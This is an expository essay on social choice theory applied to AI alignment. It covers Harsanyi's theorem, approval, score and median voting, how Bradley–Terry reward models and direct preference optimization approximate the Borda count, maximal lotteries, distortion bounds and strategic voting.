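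Now suppose people can compare levels of well-being. They can say that Rosa under A is worse off than Quentin under B, but not by how much. The clinic may then stretch or squeeze the scale, as long as it changes everyone's numbers in the same way. If it replaces each number with its square root, the totals become 7, 8 and 6, so B overtakes A. The lowest numbers become 0, 2 and 1 but stay in the same order. The clinic can therefore rank the settings by how well the worst-off patient does, which puts B first, then C, then A. This rule, maximin, is a version of John Rawls's difference principle, although Rawls applied his to basic goods such as income rather than to well-being.

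Adding up well-being requires comparing gains and losses between people, such as whether Rosa gains more from a change than Priya loses. It doesn't require knowing which of them is better off. The patients' scales must therefore share a unit but can have different zero points. Adding 10 to all of Rosa's numbers raises every option's total by 10, so A stays ahead. But the options' lowest numbers become 9, 4 and 1, so maximin would switch from B to A. With only this information, the clinic can maximize the total but can't give priority to the worst off.

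Both rules meet numerical versions of all of Arrow's conditions. So does a cruder rule that counts how many people fall below some line and has a fixed person break ties. If the line is at 3, one patient is below it under A, none under B and two under C. This rule compares people only by whether they are below the line, so it ignores how far below it they are.

Even full information doesn't settle which rule is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 for cases where people can compare both levels and gains. They added a few conditions to Arrow's, including treating people equally, disregarding anyone who is indifferent between all the options, and not always siding with whoever will be best off. The only rules that meet all the conditions are maximin, with ties broken by the next worst-off person, and rules that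 rank options by their totals, except perhaps when totals are equal. If the scale also has a meaningful zero, the clinic can add up the square roots of people's scores instead, which gives more weight to gains by people who have little. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and here it favors B.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a group should add up its members' utilities. He derived those utilities from people's attitudes to risk. Suppose Priya is indifferent between an ordinary appointment and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of her best appointment and a 40 percent chance of her worst. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the ordinary appointment has a utility of 0.6. If her preferences meet the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, she will rank gambles by their average utility.

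Harsanyi assumed that each member's ranking of gambles meets these axioms and that the group's ranking does too. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. He proved from these assumptions that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a derivation that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose the clinic is giving appointments to Priya and Quentin. Priya's ordinary appointment has a utility of 0.6 for her, and Quentin's has a utility of 0.5 for him. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get their worst appointment, to 1, when both get their best.

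1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both patients their ordinary appointments and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives Priya her ordinary appointment and Quentin his worst, and tails does the reverse. Each patient has a half chance of an ordinary appointment either way, so both are indifferent, and the group must be too.
2. The group values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. So the utility of giving both patients ordinary appointments equals the utility of giving one only to Priya plus the utility of giving one only to Quentin.
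3. Priya is indifferent between her ordinary appointment and a 60 percent chance of her best. If Quentin gets his worst appointment in any case, the group must be indifferent as well. An ordinary appointment for Priya alone is therefore worth 0.6 × *w*, where *w* is the group's utility when she gets her best and he gets his worst.
4. By the same argument, an ordinary appointment for Quentin alone is worth 0.5 × *v*, where *v* is the group's utility when he gets his best and she gets her worst. Ordinary appointments for both are worth 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*.

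The first step is the easiest to dispute. The first coin always leaves the two patients equally fortunate, while the second always leaves one worse off than the other. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first coin, even though neither patient does. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected instead to the axioms for the group. If a clinic has one good appointment and is indifferent about which patient gets it, expected utility theory requires the clinic to be indifferent between choosing a patient directly and tossing a coin, although the coin seems fairer.

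The theorem also does not determine the weights *w* and *v*. Suppose Priya's best appointment saves her a long bus ride, while Quentin's lets a doctor catch a serious illness early. Both scales run from 0 to 1, so equal weights would make the bus ride matter as much as the illness. The right weights can't be worked out from the patients' attitudes to risk, so somebody has to judge how much is at stake for each. In Harsanyi's original version, a weight could be negative. Guaranteeing positive weights requires the further assumption that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

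Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts his assumptions must act as if they were comparing people's welfare, even if those comparisons have no factual basis. Philosophers disagree about whether his theorem presupposes these comparisons or produces them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it does neither, which seems right. The weights the theorem gives to each person's interests describe how the group already trades them off, and the theorem gives no reason to think those trades are fair.

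Sen also objected that even if the weights are fair, the group may not be adding up well-being, and the economist John Weymark later made this objection precise. Suppose well-being comes in real units, and people are so cautious about it that their utility is the square root of their units. Two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2. The group will prefer the equal division although total well-being is the same, so it's prioritarian and not utilitarian. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) states the objection as follows: Harsanyi's kind of utility is only ordinal, while utilitarianism needs quantities.

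Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being has units of its own. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain her view by comparing well-being to the size of boxes. Movers can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If amounts of well-being are similarly undefined, people may define them by attitudes to risk, and Harsanyi's sum then becomes a sum of well-being. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks "twice as well off" already has a clear meaning. But the theorem also links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality, so even they must accept that if caution about one's own well-being is reasonable, the group has to give some priority to people who are worse off.

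All of this assumes people agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasize that Harsanyi's theorems extend poorly to the framework economists usually prefer, in which people may disagree about what is likely to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Two AI developers could favor a race for the same reason. Their agreement is poor evidence that the race is a good idea, because at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

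### Approval as consent

Approval voting requires much less of voters than a numerical scale does. Prasad, who argues that majority rule should mean the majority's consent, compares each option to a contract that a voter is or isn't willing to sign. He finds the same idea in Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote that an assembly should ask whether a proposed law conforms to the general will. Rousseau didn't ask whether it conforms better than the existing law, which would have been a question about preference.

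In *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule* (2019), Prasad extends four standard arguments for majority rule, including May's theorem and the Rae–Taylor theorem, to more than two options. His version of May's theorem shows that, among rules of the kind Arrow studied, a form of approval voting meets May's conditions and independence while excluding as few preferences as possible.

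It still excludes many preferences. In Arrow's framework a ballot is a person's whole ranking, so an approval ballot must represent a ranking with only two levels. The two friends who prefer pepperoni but accept cheese are excluded because they rank one acceptable option above another. If everyone's preferences had only two levels, majority preference would never produce a cycle. People who approve both of two options, or neither, would be indifferent between them, so the option with more approvals would win every head-to-head vote. Consent and majority preference therefore agree on the preferences the theorem covers, and the theorem gives no reason to choose between them.

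Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, show that the voting rule May's conditions support depends on the ballot. If each voter names one option, plurality rule is the only rule that meets the conditions. If voters can mark several options, a similar argument singles out approval voting, but it requires a stronger form of anonymity, under which the result depends only on how many marks each option gets and not on which marks appear on the same ballot. So May's conditions can justify a way of counting votes once a group has chosen its ballot, but not the choice of ballot.

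Prasad also argues that approval voting meets independence, because adding an option doesn't change the number of marks for the others. That holds only if voters keep their marks the same. Suppose five people value three options as follows:

| Number of voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose also that they approve every option they value above the average of those on the ballot. With only A and B on the ballot, three people approve A and two approve B, so A wins. If someone adds C, which nobody wants, the average for the first three people falls from 8 to about 5.3. They now approve B as well, and B wins by 5 to 3. Adding C changes the winner by changing which options people approve, even though the approvals are counted the same way.

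This wouldn't happen if everyone approved whatever they valued above 5, because B would win by 5 to 3 both times. The contract analogy suggests a fixed standard like this, since people decide whether to sign a contract by considering what happens if they don't. A ballot on AI rules could ask, "Would you accept this rule rather than keep the present one?" That would make marks more stable, but it would also turn consent into a comparison with the status quo, which Prasad wanted to avoid. Without a stated fallback, two people with the same preferences may draw the line in different places, and their marks would then be counted as disagreement.

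### Scores and grades

Under score voting, people rate each option on a scale, such as 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. If the five people report the values in the table, B wins with 38 points to A's 30. This rule uses the strength of their preferences, which approval voting mostly discards.

But score voting can react to a hopeless option in the same way. Many people give their favorite option 10 and their least favorite 0. If voters do this when only A and B are available, the first three give B a 0 instead of a 6, and A wins by 30 to 20. Stretching everyone's scores to the same range also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to measuring well-being this way because it treats a person content with cheap food as no better off than someone who insists on caviar and gets it.

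The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki suggest grading options with words such as "good" and "poor" and choosing the option with the highest median grade. If the five people's numbers are treated as grades, A wins with a median of 10 to B's 6. A median needs only a shared order of grades, whereas a total also needs equal steps between them. In Sen's classification, the median requires comparable levels and the total requires comparable gains.

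Median grading meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, but a grade such as "good" has to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may have very different standards for giving each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A result close to Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies. A company that wants users to grade AI answers should therefore give them worked examples of each grade and check that different users apply the grades in the same way.

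Errors may matter less in large groups. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proves that under certain statistical conditions, very noisy information about utilities and how they compare between people is often sufficient to find an option with nearly the highest total utility. Even the Borda count or approval voting can find such an option. This is encouraging for a national vote, but averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If one community habitually understates its complaints, a larger sample will give a more precise estimate that is still biased.

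### Whether anyone can measure these things

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that each of several ways to measure well-being directly builds in an assumption. Health economists may ask how many people with one condition a program would have to help to do as much good as helping one person with a different condition, which assumes that benefits to different people add up. They may instead ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in full health, which assumes that well-being adds up over time. A third method counts the smallest improvements a person can notice, so it assigns larger gains to people who notice smaller differences.

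Estimates of how much people value the future vary enormously. Baum cites a 2002 review of 41 studies in which the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people value later gains and losses less than present ones, ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity. At minus 6 percent, a harm fifty years from now would count about 22 times as much as the same harm today, while at an infinite rate it wouldn't count at all. Some of the spread is real, because people may treat money and health differently, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers questioned or observed people. If an AI system learned its concern for future generations from one of these studies, that concern would depend a good deal on the study's method.

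What people say differs from what they do, as in Baum's example of an environmentalist who drives fast. People give up nothing by answering a survey, and *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that their circumstances can keep them from acting on their values. Baum considers letting designers use whichever measure gives the better result, but the designers would then need their own view of which result is better.

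Some AI researchers would rather measure what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Baum doubts that this always gives better results. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. Designers would also have to decide whether to imagine people reflecting alone or in a group, and when the reflection stops.

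Some people can't trade one value for another. One person may hold that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. An AI system that measured these views could find two opposing preferences, both infinitely strong. A designer can cap the strength of any one view, but as Baum says, that misrepresents people who hold such values.

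### Forced choices and repeated judgments

Raters shown two AI answers usually have to pick one, even when they can't compare them. For example, one answer to a person with a serious illness might be franker and the other kinder. A rater who has to choose may in effect pick at random, and pick the other answer next time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a system learning from such choices will model the rater as reasoning badly, when the only problem is that she had no way to report that she couldn't compare the answers.

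Being unable to compare two answers differs from being indifferent between them. If a rater is indifferent, a small improvement to one answer, such as a clearer second sentence, will lead her to choose it. If she can't compare them, she will probably still hesitate. A developer who sees only that she picks each answer half the time can't tell which is the case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the standard model of noisy choice for assuming that people can always compare two options. Under that model, an even split means that the two answers are equally good.

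Experiments suggest that incomplete or unstable preferences are common. In two decision experiments cited by Li and published by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in 2019, about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. The participants were not rating AI answers, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for AI training.

To find that rate, a developer would have to show the same rater the same pair of answers twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten her first choice. If raters repeat their choice 80 percent of the time, and slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, each choice matches the rater's settled preference about 89 percent of the time. Two raters with identical preferences would also disagree on about 20 percent of pairs. A company whose raters disagree that often can't tell, without repeated judgments, whether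 they have different values or share the same preferences and sometimes slip, and voting rules can help only with differences in values.

Even highly consistent choices may be a poor guide to what raters value. A rater who always favors the longer answer is perfectly consistent, but may not think on reflection that length makes an answer good.

### Asking for values and reasons

Some researchers conclude that preferences are the wrong thing to measure. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences mix values with addiction, fashion and social pressure. If a person puts career before relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to filter out choices that people make while addicted or misinformed, but they first have to define what counts as addicted or misinformed.

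A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it. Edelman and colleagues imagine two groups that disagree about whether to restrict harmful speech. One values free speech because it helps people find the truth, and the other puts dignity and safety first. The groups could answer each other's arguments and perhaps change their minds, but their rankings make the dispute look like a difference in taste. Reasons also help with new cases. If users reject an answer for being condescending, a system given that reason can avoid condescension elsewhere, while one given only the rejection has to guess which feature they disliked.

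Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and stop treating anyone's preferences as the target. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on caring for the whole person and physicians on accurate diagnosis. Averaging their preferences could blur two roles the hospital needs to keep distinct, even though both professions accept principles such as respect for patients' autonomy.

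These proposals also have problems. Edelman and colleagues object that filtering preferences requires outside judgments about what is good for people, but separating real values from mere impulses requires similar judgments. People can also give respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds. A group that records reasons still has to decide what to do when they conflict, and voting on each reason separately can lead to the kind of contradiction that List and Pettit described. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

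A developer can use raters' reasons without discarding their preferences. If raters explained each choice in a sentence, the developer could check complaints about a wrong dose against a medical reference and use the votes to settle matters of taste, such as tone.

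## What AI training learns from people's comparisons

Training a reward model on many people's choices between answers implicitly aggregates their preferences. Under simplifying assumptions, the model ranks answers as the Borda count would.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that a person picks answer *y* over answer *z* with probability

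σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point gives *y* a 73 percent chance, a lead of 2 points gives it 88 percent, and each further point adds less.

Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) to a total called the loss. The penalty is small when the winner scores much higher than the loser and large when it scores much lower. If 60 percent of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the loss is lowest when σ of the score gap is 0.6, which puts the blunt answer about 0.41 points ahead.

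In Halpern and colleagues' idealized formula for the last stage of training, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(*kr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *k* measures how strongly the developer optimizes for it. If the two answers start out equally likely, then with *k* = 1 the blunt answer becomes 1.5 times as likely as the gentle one, which matches the 60–40 split. With *k* = 10, it becomes 58 times as likely, so the model gives the blunt answer about 98 percent of the time.

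### Why the scores follow the Borda count

With three or more answers, each answer's score depends on how people compare it with all the others. Halpern and colleagues prove the exact relationship for an ideal case in which the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer to each of the others, and the reward model can give any answer any score.

Suppose that raters see pairs of answers drawn at random from a pool, and let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. The proof has two steps:

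1. At the lowest loss, no small change to *r*(*y*) can reduce the loss further. Differentiating the loss shows that this requires the average of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) over the pool to equal the average of *P*(*y*, *z*). The scores therefore predict the right overall win rate for *y*, even if they get individual contests wrong.
2. The average of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) rises with *t*. An answer with a higher overall win rate must therefore have a higher score.

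If every answer is equally common in the pool, the overall win rate is the Borda count on a different scale, because both add up an answer's pairwise victories. If some answers are more common, victories over them count for more in the win rate. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the first step's equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

Many developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that this method also follows the Borda count. The answers with the highest win rates gain the most in probability relative to the starting model.

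Real training can depart from this pattern. *Aggregation* points out that developers may show raters too many long or controversial answers, or have different groups of people judge different pairs. Developers also often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which can look like mere data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then rank answers by how many majority contests they win, which is a different voting rule.

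Training on pooled comparisons cannot implement some voting rules. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines a training method as implementing a voting rule if it reaches that rule's result for every profile of rankings, using only the share of people who prefer each option to each other option. If half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Plurality rule gives a tie between A and C in the first case and between B and C in the second. Because the pooled comparisons are identical in both cases, no method that uses only them can implement plurality rule.

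The Borda count tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others dislike. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size value summaries of different lengths as follows:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value. But under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons with each of the others, so it gets the highest score. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. A developer who cared most about the worst-off group might be happy with the result, since the medium summary is the only one that every group values above zero.

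### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda result for the five voters changed when two of them moved a third option. With AI answers, the scores can change without anyone changing their mind, because they depend on how common each answer is in the pool. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

B has a higher average value than A and narrowly beats it head to head. But A wins 57 percent of its comparisons with C, while B wins only 52 percent. If A and B are equally common in the pool, B gets the higher score when C makes up 2 percent of it, but A does when C makes up 4 percent. A language model could cause that change by writing two paraphrases of C instead of one, and collecting more ratings wouldn't put B back ahead.

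Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups valued each option and then varied how common each option was in the pool. This could change the ranking on 306 questions (20 percent) and the top option on 136 (9 percent). For half of the 306, shifting less than a quarter of the pool from some options to others was enough to change the ranking. The survey responses were real, but the researchers had to infer the pairwise comparisons from a model of noisy choice.

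Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang that keeps near-copies of an answer from changing the scores much. Each answer gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Ten paraphrases together therefore get about the weight that one of them would have had alone. Training then multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of its two answers.

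The guarantee holds only if people's preferences change smoothly with the distance between answers, and somebody has to define that distance. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" are close by most measures of text similarity, but the difference matters to patients.

### Unanimous preferences that training can reverse

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher, and so does a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models are more restricted because they calculate scores from an answer's features, which lets them score answers nobody has rated. Adjusting one answer's score therefore changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 proof that a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, can score an answer below one that every rater likes less.

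Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show why with an example that needs only one rater. In this version of it, answers have two features, detail and warmth, and the rater cares twice as much about warmth:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The only rater prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, which limits how far apart the scores can be. Weights in the rater's proportions would rank all three answers correctly, with a loss of 1.68. But training can reduce the loss to 1.34 by putting almost all the weight on detail, which widens A's lead over the other two answers and wrongly puts B above C.

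The limit on the weights is artificial when there is one rater. Disagreement among several raters has a similar effect, because a large gap that fits one rater's choice adds a large penalty if another rater chose the opposite.

A more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores given by a polynomial of any fixed degree, or by a simple neural network of any fixed width with limits on its parameters. In the proof for polynomials, two groups of raters disagree about every pair of answers except one, and the reward model gets that pair wrong. The example needs eight answers for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, so the theorem gives little indication of how often a large reward model would make this mistake on ordinary ratings.

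The problem may matter more for written principles than for large groups of raters, who rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter that compares two answers. A reward model could then favor an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than the other.

They also find that choosing the comparisons carefully can restore unanimity for linear reward models. In the example, A differs from the other two answers at least seven times as much as they differ from each other, so comparisons involving A have more influence on the weights. If the two answers in every pair are equally far apart, and the differences between them point equally in all directions, unanimity holds under some further assumptions, though a developer can only approximate such a set of pairs. Even when unanimity holds, the scores can contradict the majority on some pairs when the majority's preferences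 form a consistent ranking.

Nasipuri and colleagues change the reward model rather than the comparisons. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward model can rank them only in that order or in reverse, so it can't put the middle one first even if everyone prefers it. Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each answer's score and calculate the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and all the majority preferences left after they break cycles.

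These corrections don't help with new answers, because nobody has calculated corrections for them. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes mistakes that the linear part makes on its own. In a test on people's rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, this version's linear part violated unanimous and majority preferences 16 percent less often than a standard linear reward model.

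### Majority cycles and choosing at random

In Mishra's example, 55 percent of raters prefer A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A. Scores can't form a cycle, so a reward model has to contradict at least one of these majorities. On average, B wins 60 percent of its comparisons with the other two answers, C wins 47.5 percent and A wins 42.5 percent. An unrestricted reward model therefore ranks them B, C, A, although most raters prefer A to B. A developer who looked only at the scores wouldn't know that the majorities formed a cycle.

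A maximal lottery chooses an answer at random instead of ranking the answers. It sets the probabilities so that no single answer or mixture of answers would beat it on average. One way to find these probabilities is to work out the best strategy in a game where two players each choose an answer in secret, and each player's payoff is the majority margin for their answer over the other player's.

In Mishra's example, the margins are 10 points for A over B, 50 for B over C and 40 for C over A. The lottery picks A with probability 50 percent, B with 40 percent and C with 10 percent, so its most likely pick is the option with the lowest Borda score. Against an opponent who always plays A, the lottery loses 10 points when it draws B and gains 40 when it draws C, which averages out to zero. It also breaks even against B and against C.

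When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery picks it every time. If 60 percent of people prefer the blunt answer and 40 percent the gentle one, everyone gets the blunt one. A maximal lottery settles cycles by choosing at random, but it gives a minority no more influence than majority rule does. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the other answers' chances, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, no matter how close they are.

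Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and others introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to training. Developers build a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, without giving either answer a score of its own. They then have the language model compete against versions of itself and reward it for answers that the first model predicts people would prefer.

### What pooled comparisons hide

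Reward learning and maximal lotteries both start from the share of people who prefer each answer. Neither can reliably recover how strongly those people prefer it. Suppose a quarter of people prefer answer *y* to answer *z* by 1.88 units, and everyone else prefers *z* by 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people in the first group choose *y* 86.8 percent of the time, and the others choose it 37.8 percent of the time. Overall, *y* wins

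0.25 × 0.868 + 0.75 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50,

or half of the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Yet *y* is better on average, by 0.25 × 1.88 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.095 units.

This happens because the curve σ flattens. The first group's preference is nearly four times as strong as the other group's, but it moves the chance of choosing *y* only three times as far from 50 percent. If the first group preferred *y* by 1.8 units instead, *y* would lose slightly more than half of the comparisons and still be better on average. More ratings would then only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that this kind of error is possible unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the strength of the preference.

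The model also measures the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses. Someone with a slight preference who always chooses the same way would appear to care enormously. So even if a developer could recover these strengths perfectly, they might be a poor measure of how much each person stands to gain.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio between the highest average value that any choice could achieve and the average value of what the method chooses. They assume that each person values each answer between 0 and 1, and that a number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99 percent of cases, β is about 4.6.

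The bounds all use the quantity *D* = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is close to β/2 when β is large. They apply when data is unlimited and the trained model is not required to stay close to the starting model.

| Method | Distortion | If β is 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least *D* when there are many answers | at least 2.34 |
| Maximal lottery | *D* | 2.34 |
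| Reward learning (Borda) | more than *D*, at most *D*² | between 2.34 and 5.5 |

A distortion of 2.34 means that, in the worst case, people get 43 percent of the average value they could have had. For large β, reward learning has a distortion of at least about β, or twice that of the maximal lottery.

In the example behind the first row, a small minority values one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and gives all the others the same tiny value. If the minority is the right size, every comparison splits evenly. The special answer's average value is 2.34 times that of any other, but no method can do better than guess which answer it is.

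The other two rows come from drawing straight lines above and below the curve σ. These lines limit the error in using a win rate to measure a difference in average value to a factor of *D*. The maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best possible choice, so the proof applies this factor only once. The proof for the Borda count applies it twice because it compares both the winner and the best answer with the whole pool.

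People's inconsistency helps because it shows how strongly they prefer one answer to another. If everyone always chose the answer they valued more, a strong preference would look exactly like a weak one, and the Borda count's distortion would have no limit.

Reward learning can do much worse when the developer keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose that answer C is in nearly all the comparisons, but the starting model almost never gives it, so training can only move the model between A and B. Of the people comparing answers, 96 percent value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4 percent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. With β at 4.6, B beats C in 4.9 percent of comparisons and A beats C in 4.6 percent. B therefore gets a higher score than A, and training moves the model toward B, even though the average value of B is 0.04 and that of A is 0.21.

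Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β, and can be unbounded if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. Nash learning's distortion stays at *D*, measured against the best model that is equally close to the starting model. But the bad cases for reward learning depend on raters comparing answers very different from those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. Their bounds describe the worst case and don't measure how much value existing chatbots lose.

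The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, so the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one below it. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues warn that the ranking can be very sensitive to which models the site pairs.

### Asking each person more than once

A developer can learn more by asking the same people again. Suppose each person compares *y* and *z* twice and answers independently each time. If everyone is indifferent, a person's two answers match 50 percent of the time. In the example with preferences of 1.88 and 0.5 units, they match 59 percent of the time, which shows that people have preferences and disagree.

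It takes three comparisons to show which side feels more strongly, because with only two the results would be identical if *y* and *z* traded places. In the example, more people choose *y* all three times (20.4 percent) than *z* (18.1 percent), because the people with the strongest preferences favor *y*.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out a general rule for how many repeated comparisons are needed to rank AI models by average value. The smaller the gap between two models, the more times some people must repeat a comparison on the same task, but the number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap. With a simpler method that averages each person's estimated preferences, it can grow with 1/gap². They also give a method that varies how often it asks each person. In one set of simulations, this method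 needed only 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person and task on average.

These results assume that people's repeated answers are independent, which is unlikely if people remember what they said before. They also assume that the developer knows how reliably people choose. Aiyer and Shao tested their methods on preferences they constructed from Chatbot Arena votes, without asking anyone to repeat a comparison. An early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

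Fewer questions are enough if people's preferences have a simple structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that answers have known features and that each person's value for an answer is a weighted sum of those features. A developer can then find the answer with the highest average value by asking each person to compare just one pair of answers, as long as different people get different pairs. This works because the features link what people say about one pair to what they would say about another.

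One comparison per person doesn't show how unequally people benefit. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are the same, but a group that cares about equality would prefer the first. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, two comparisons per person reveal the full distribution of preferences, including this difference. One comparison per person is enough if people also report whether their preference is strong.

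Their model assumes that the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features. It also gives everyone's preferences the same overall strength, so the answer with the highest average in this model might not be best if it would seriously harm a few people.

Shirali and colleagues tested another way to use information about raters. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on real chatbot conversations with simulated preferences from three groups of users, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. After standard direct preference optimization, the model's ordering of two answers matched the groups' average preference in 67.4 percent of test cases. Training only on choices that all three groups agreed on raised this to 71.7 percent. Agreement is informative because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all the groups choose one answer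 rather than all choosing the other depend on the sum of their preferences. But the method discards every comparison on which the groups disagree, and it requires the developer to know which groups exist and to get ratings from all of them.

A less demanding approach needs only pairs of choices by the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that these pairs can partly correct direct preference optimization, because they reveal how much preferences vary. According to Ge and colleagues, developers typically don't record which rater made which choice. Attaching a random code to each rater's choices would allow this correction without revealing anyone's name. The correction would still depend on raters reporting their preferences honestly.

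## Strategic voting and honest reports

A voting rule can only combine the preferences that people report, and people sometimes do better by reporting false ones. In the example used for Arrow's independence condition, three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Suppose they use the Borda count, with ties broken alphabetically.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
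| Everyone votes honestly | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One A supporter reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| All three A supporters report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| They do so, and both B supporters report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

In the second row, one voter gets her favorite by pretending to prefer C to B, although she likes C least. In the last row, C wins even though nobody ranks it first and a majority ranks it last. B's supporters have good reason to switch, because they prefer C to A. A's supporters would have done better by voting honestly and accepting B.

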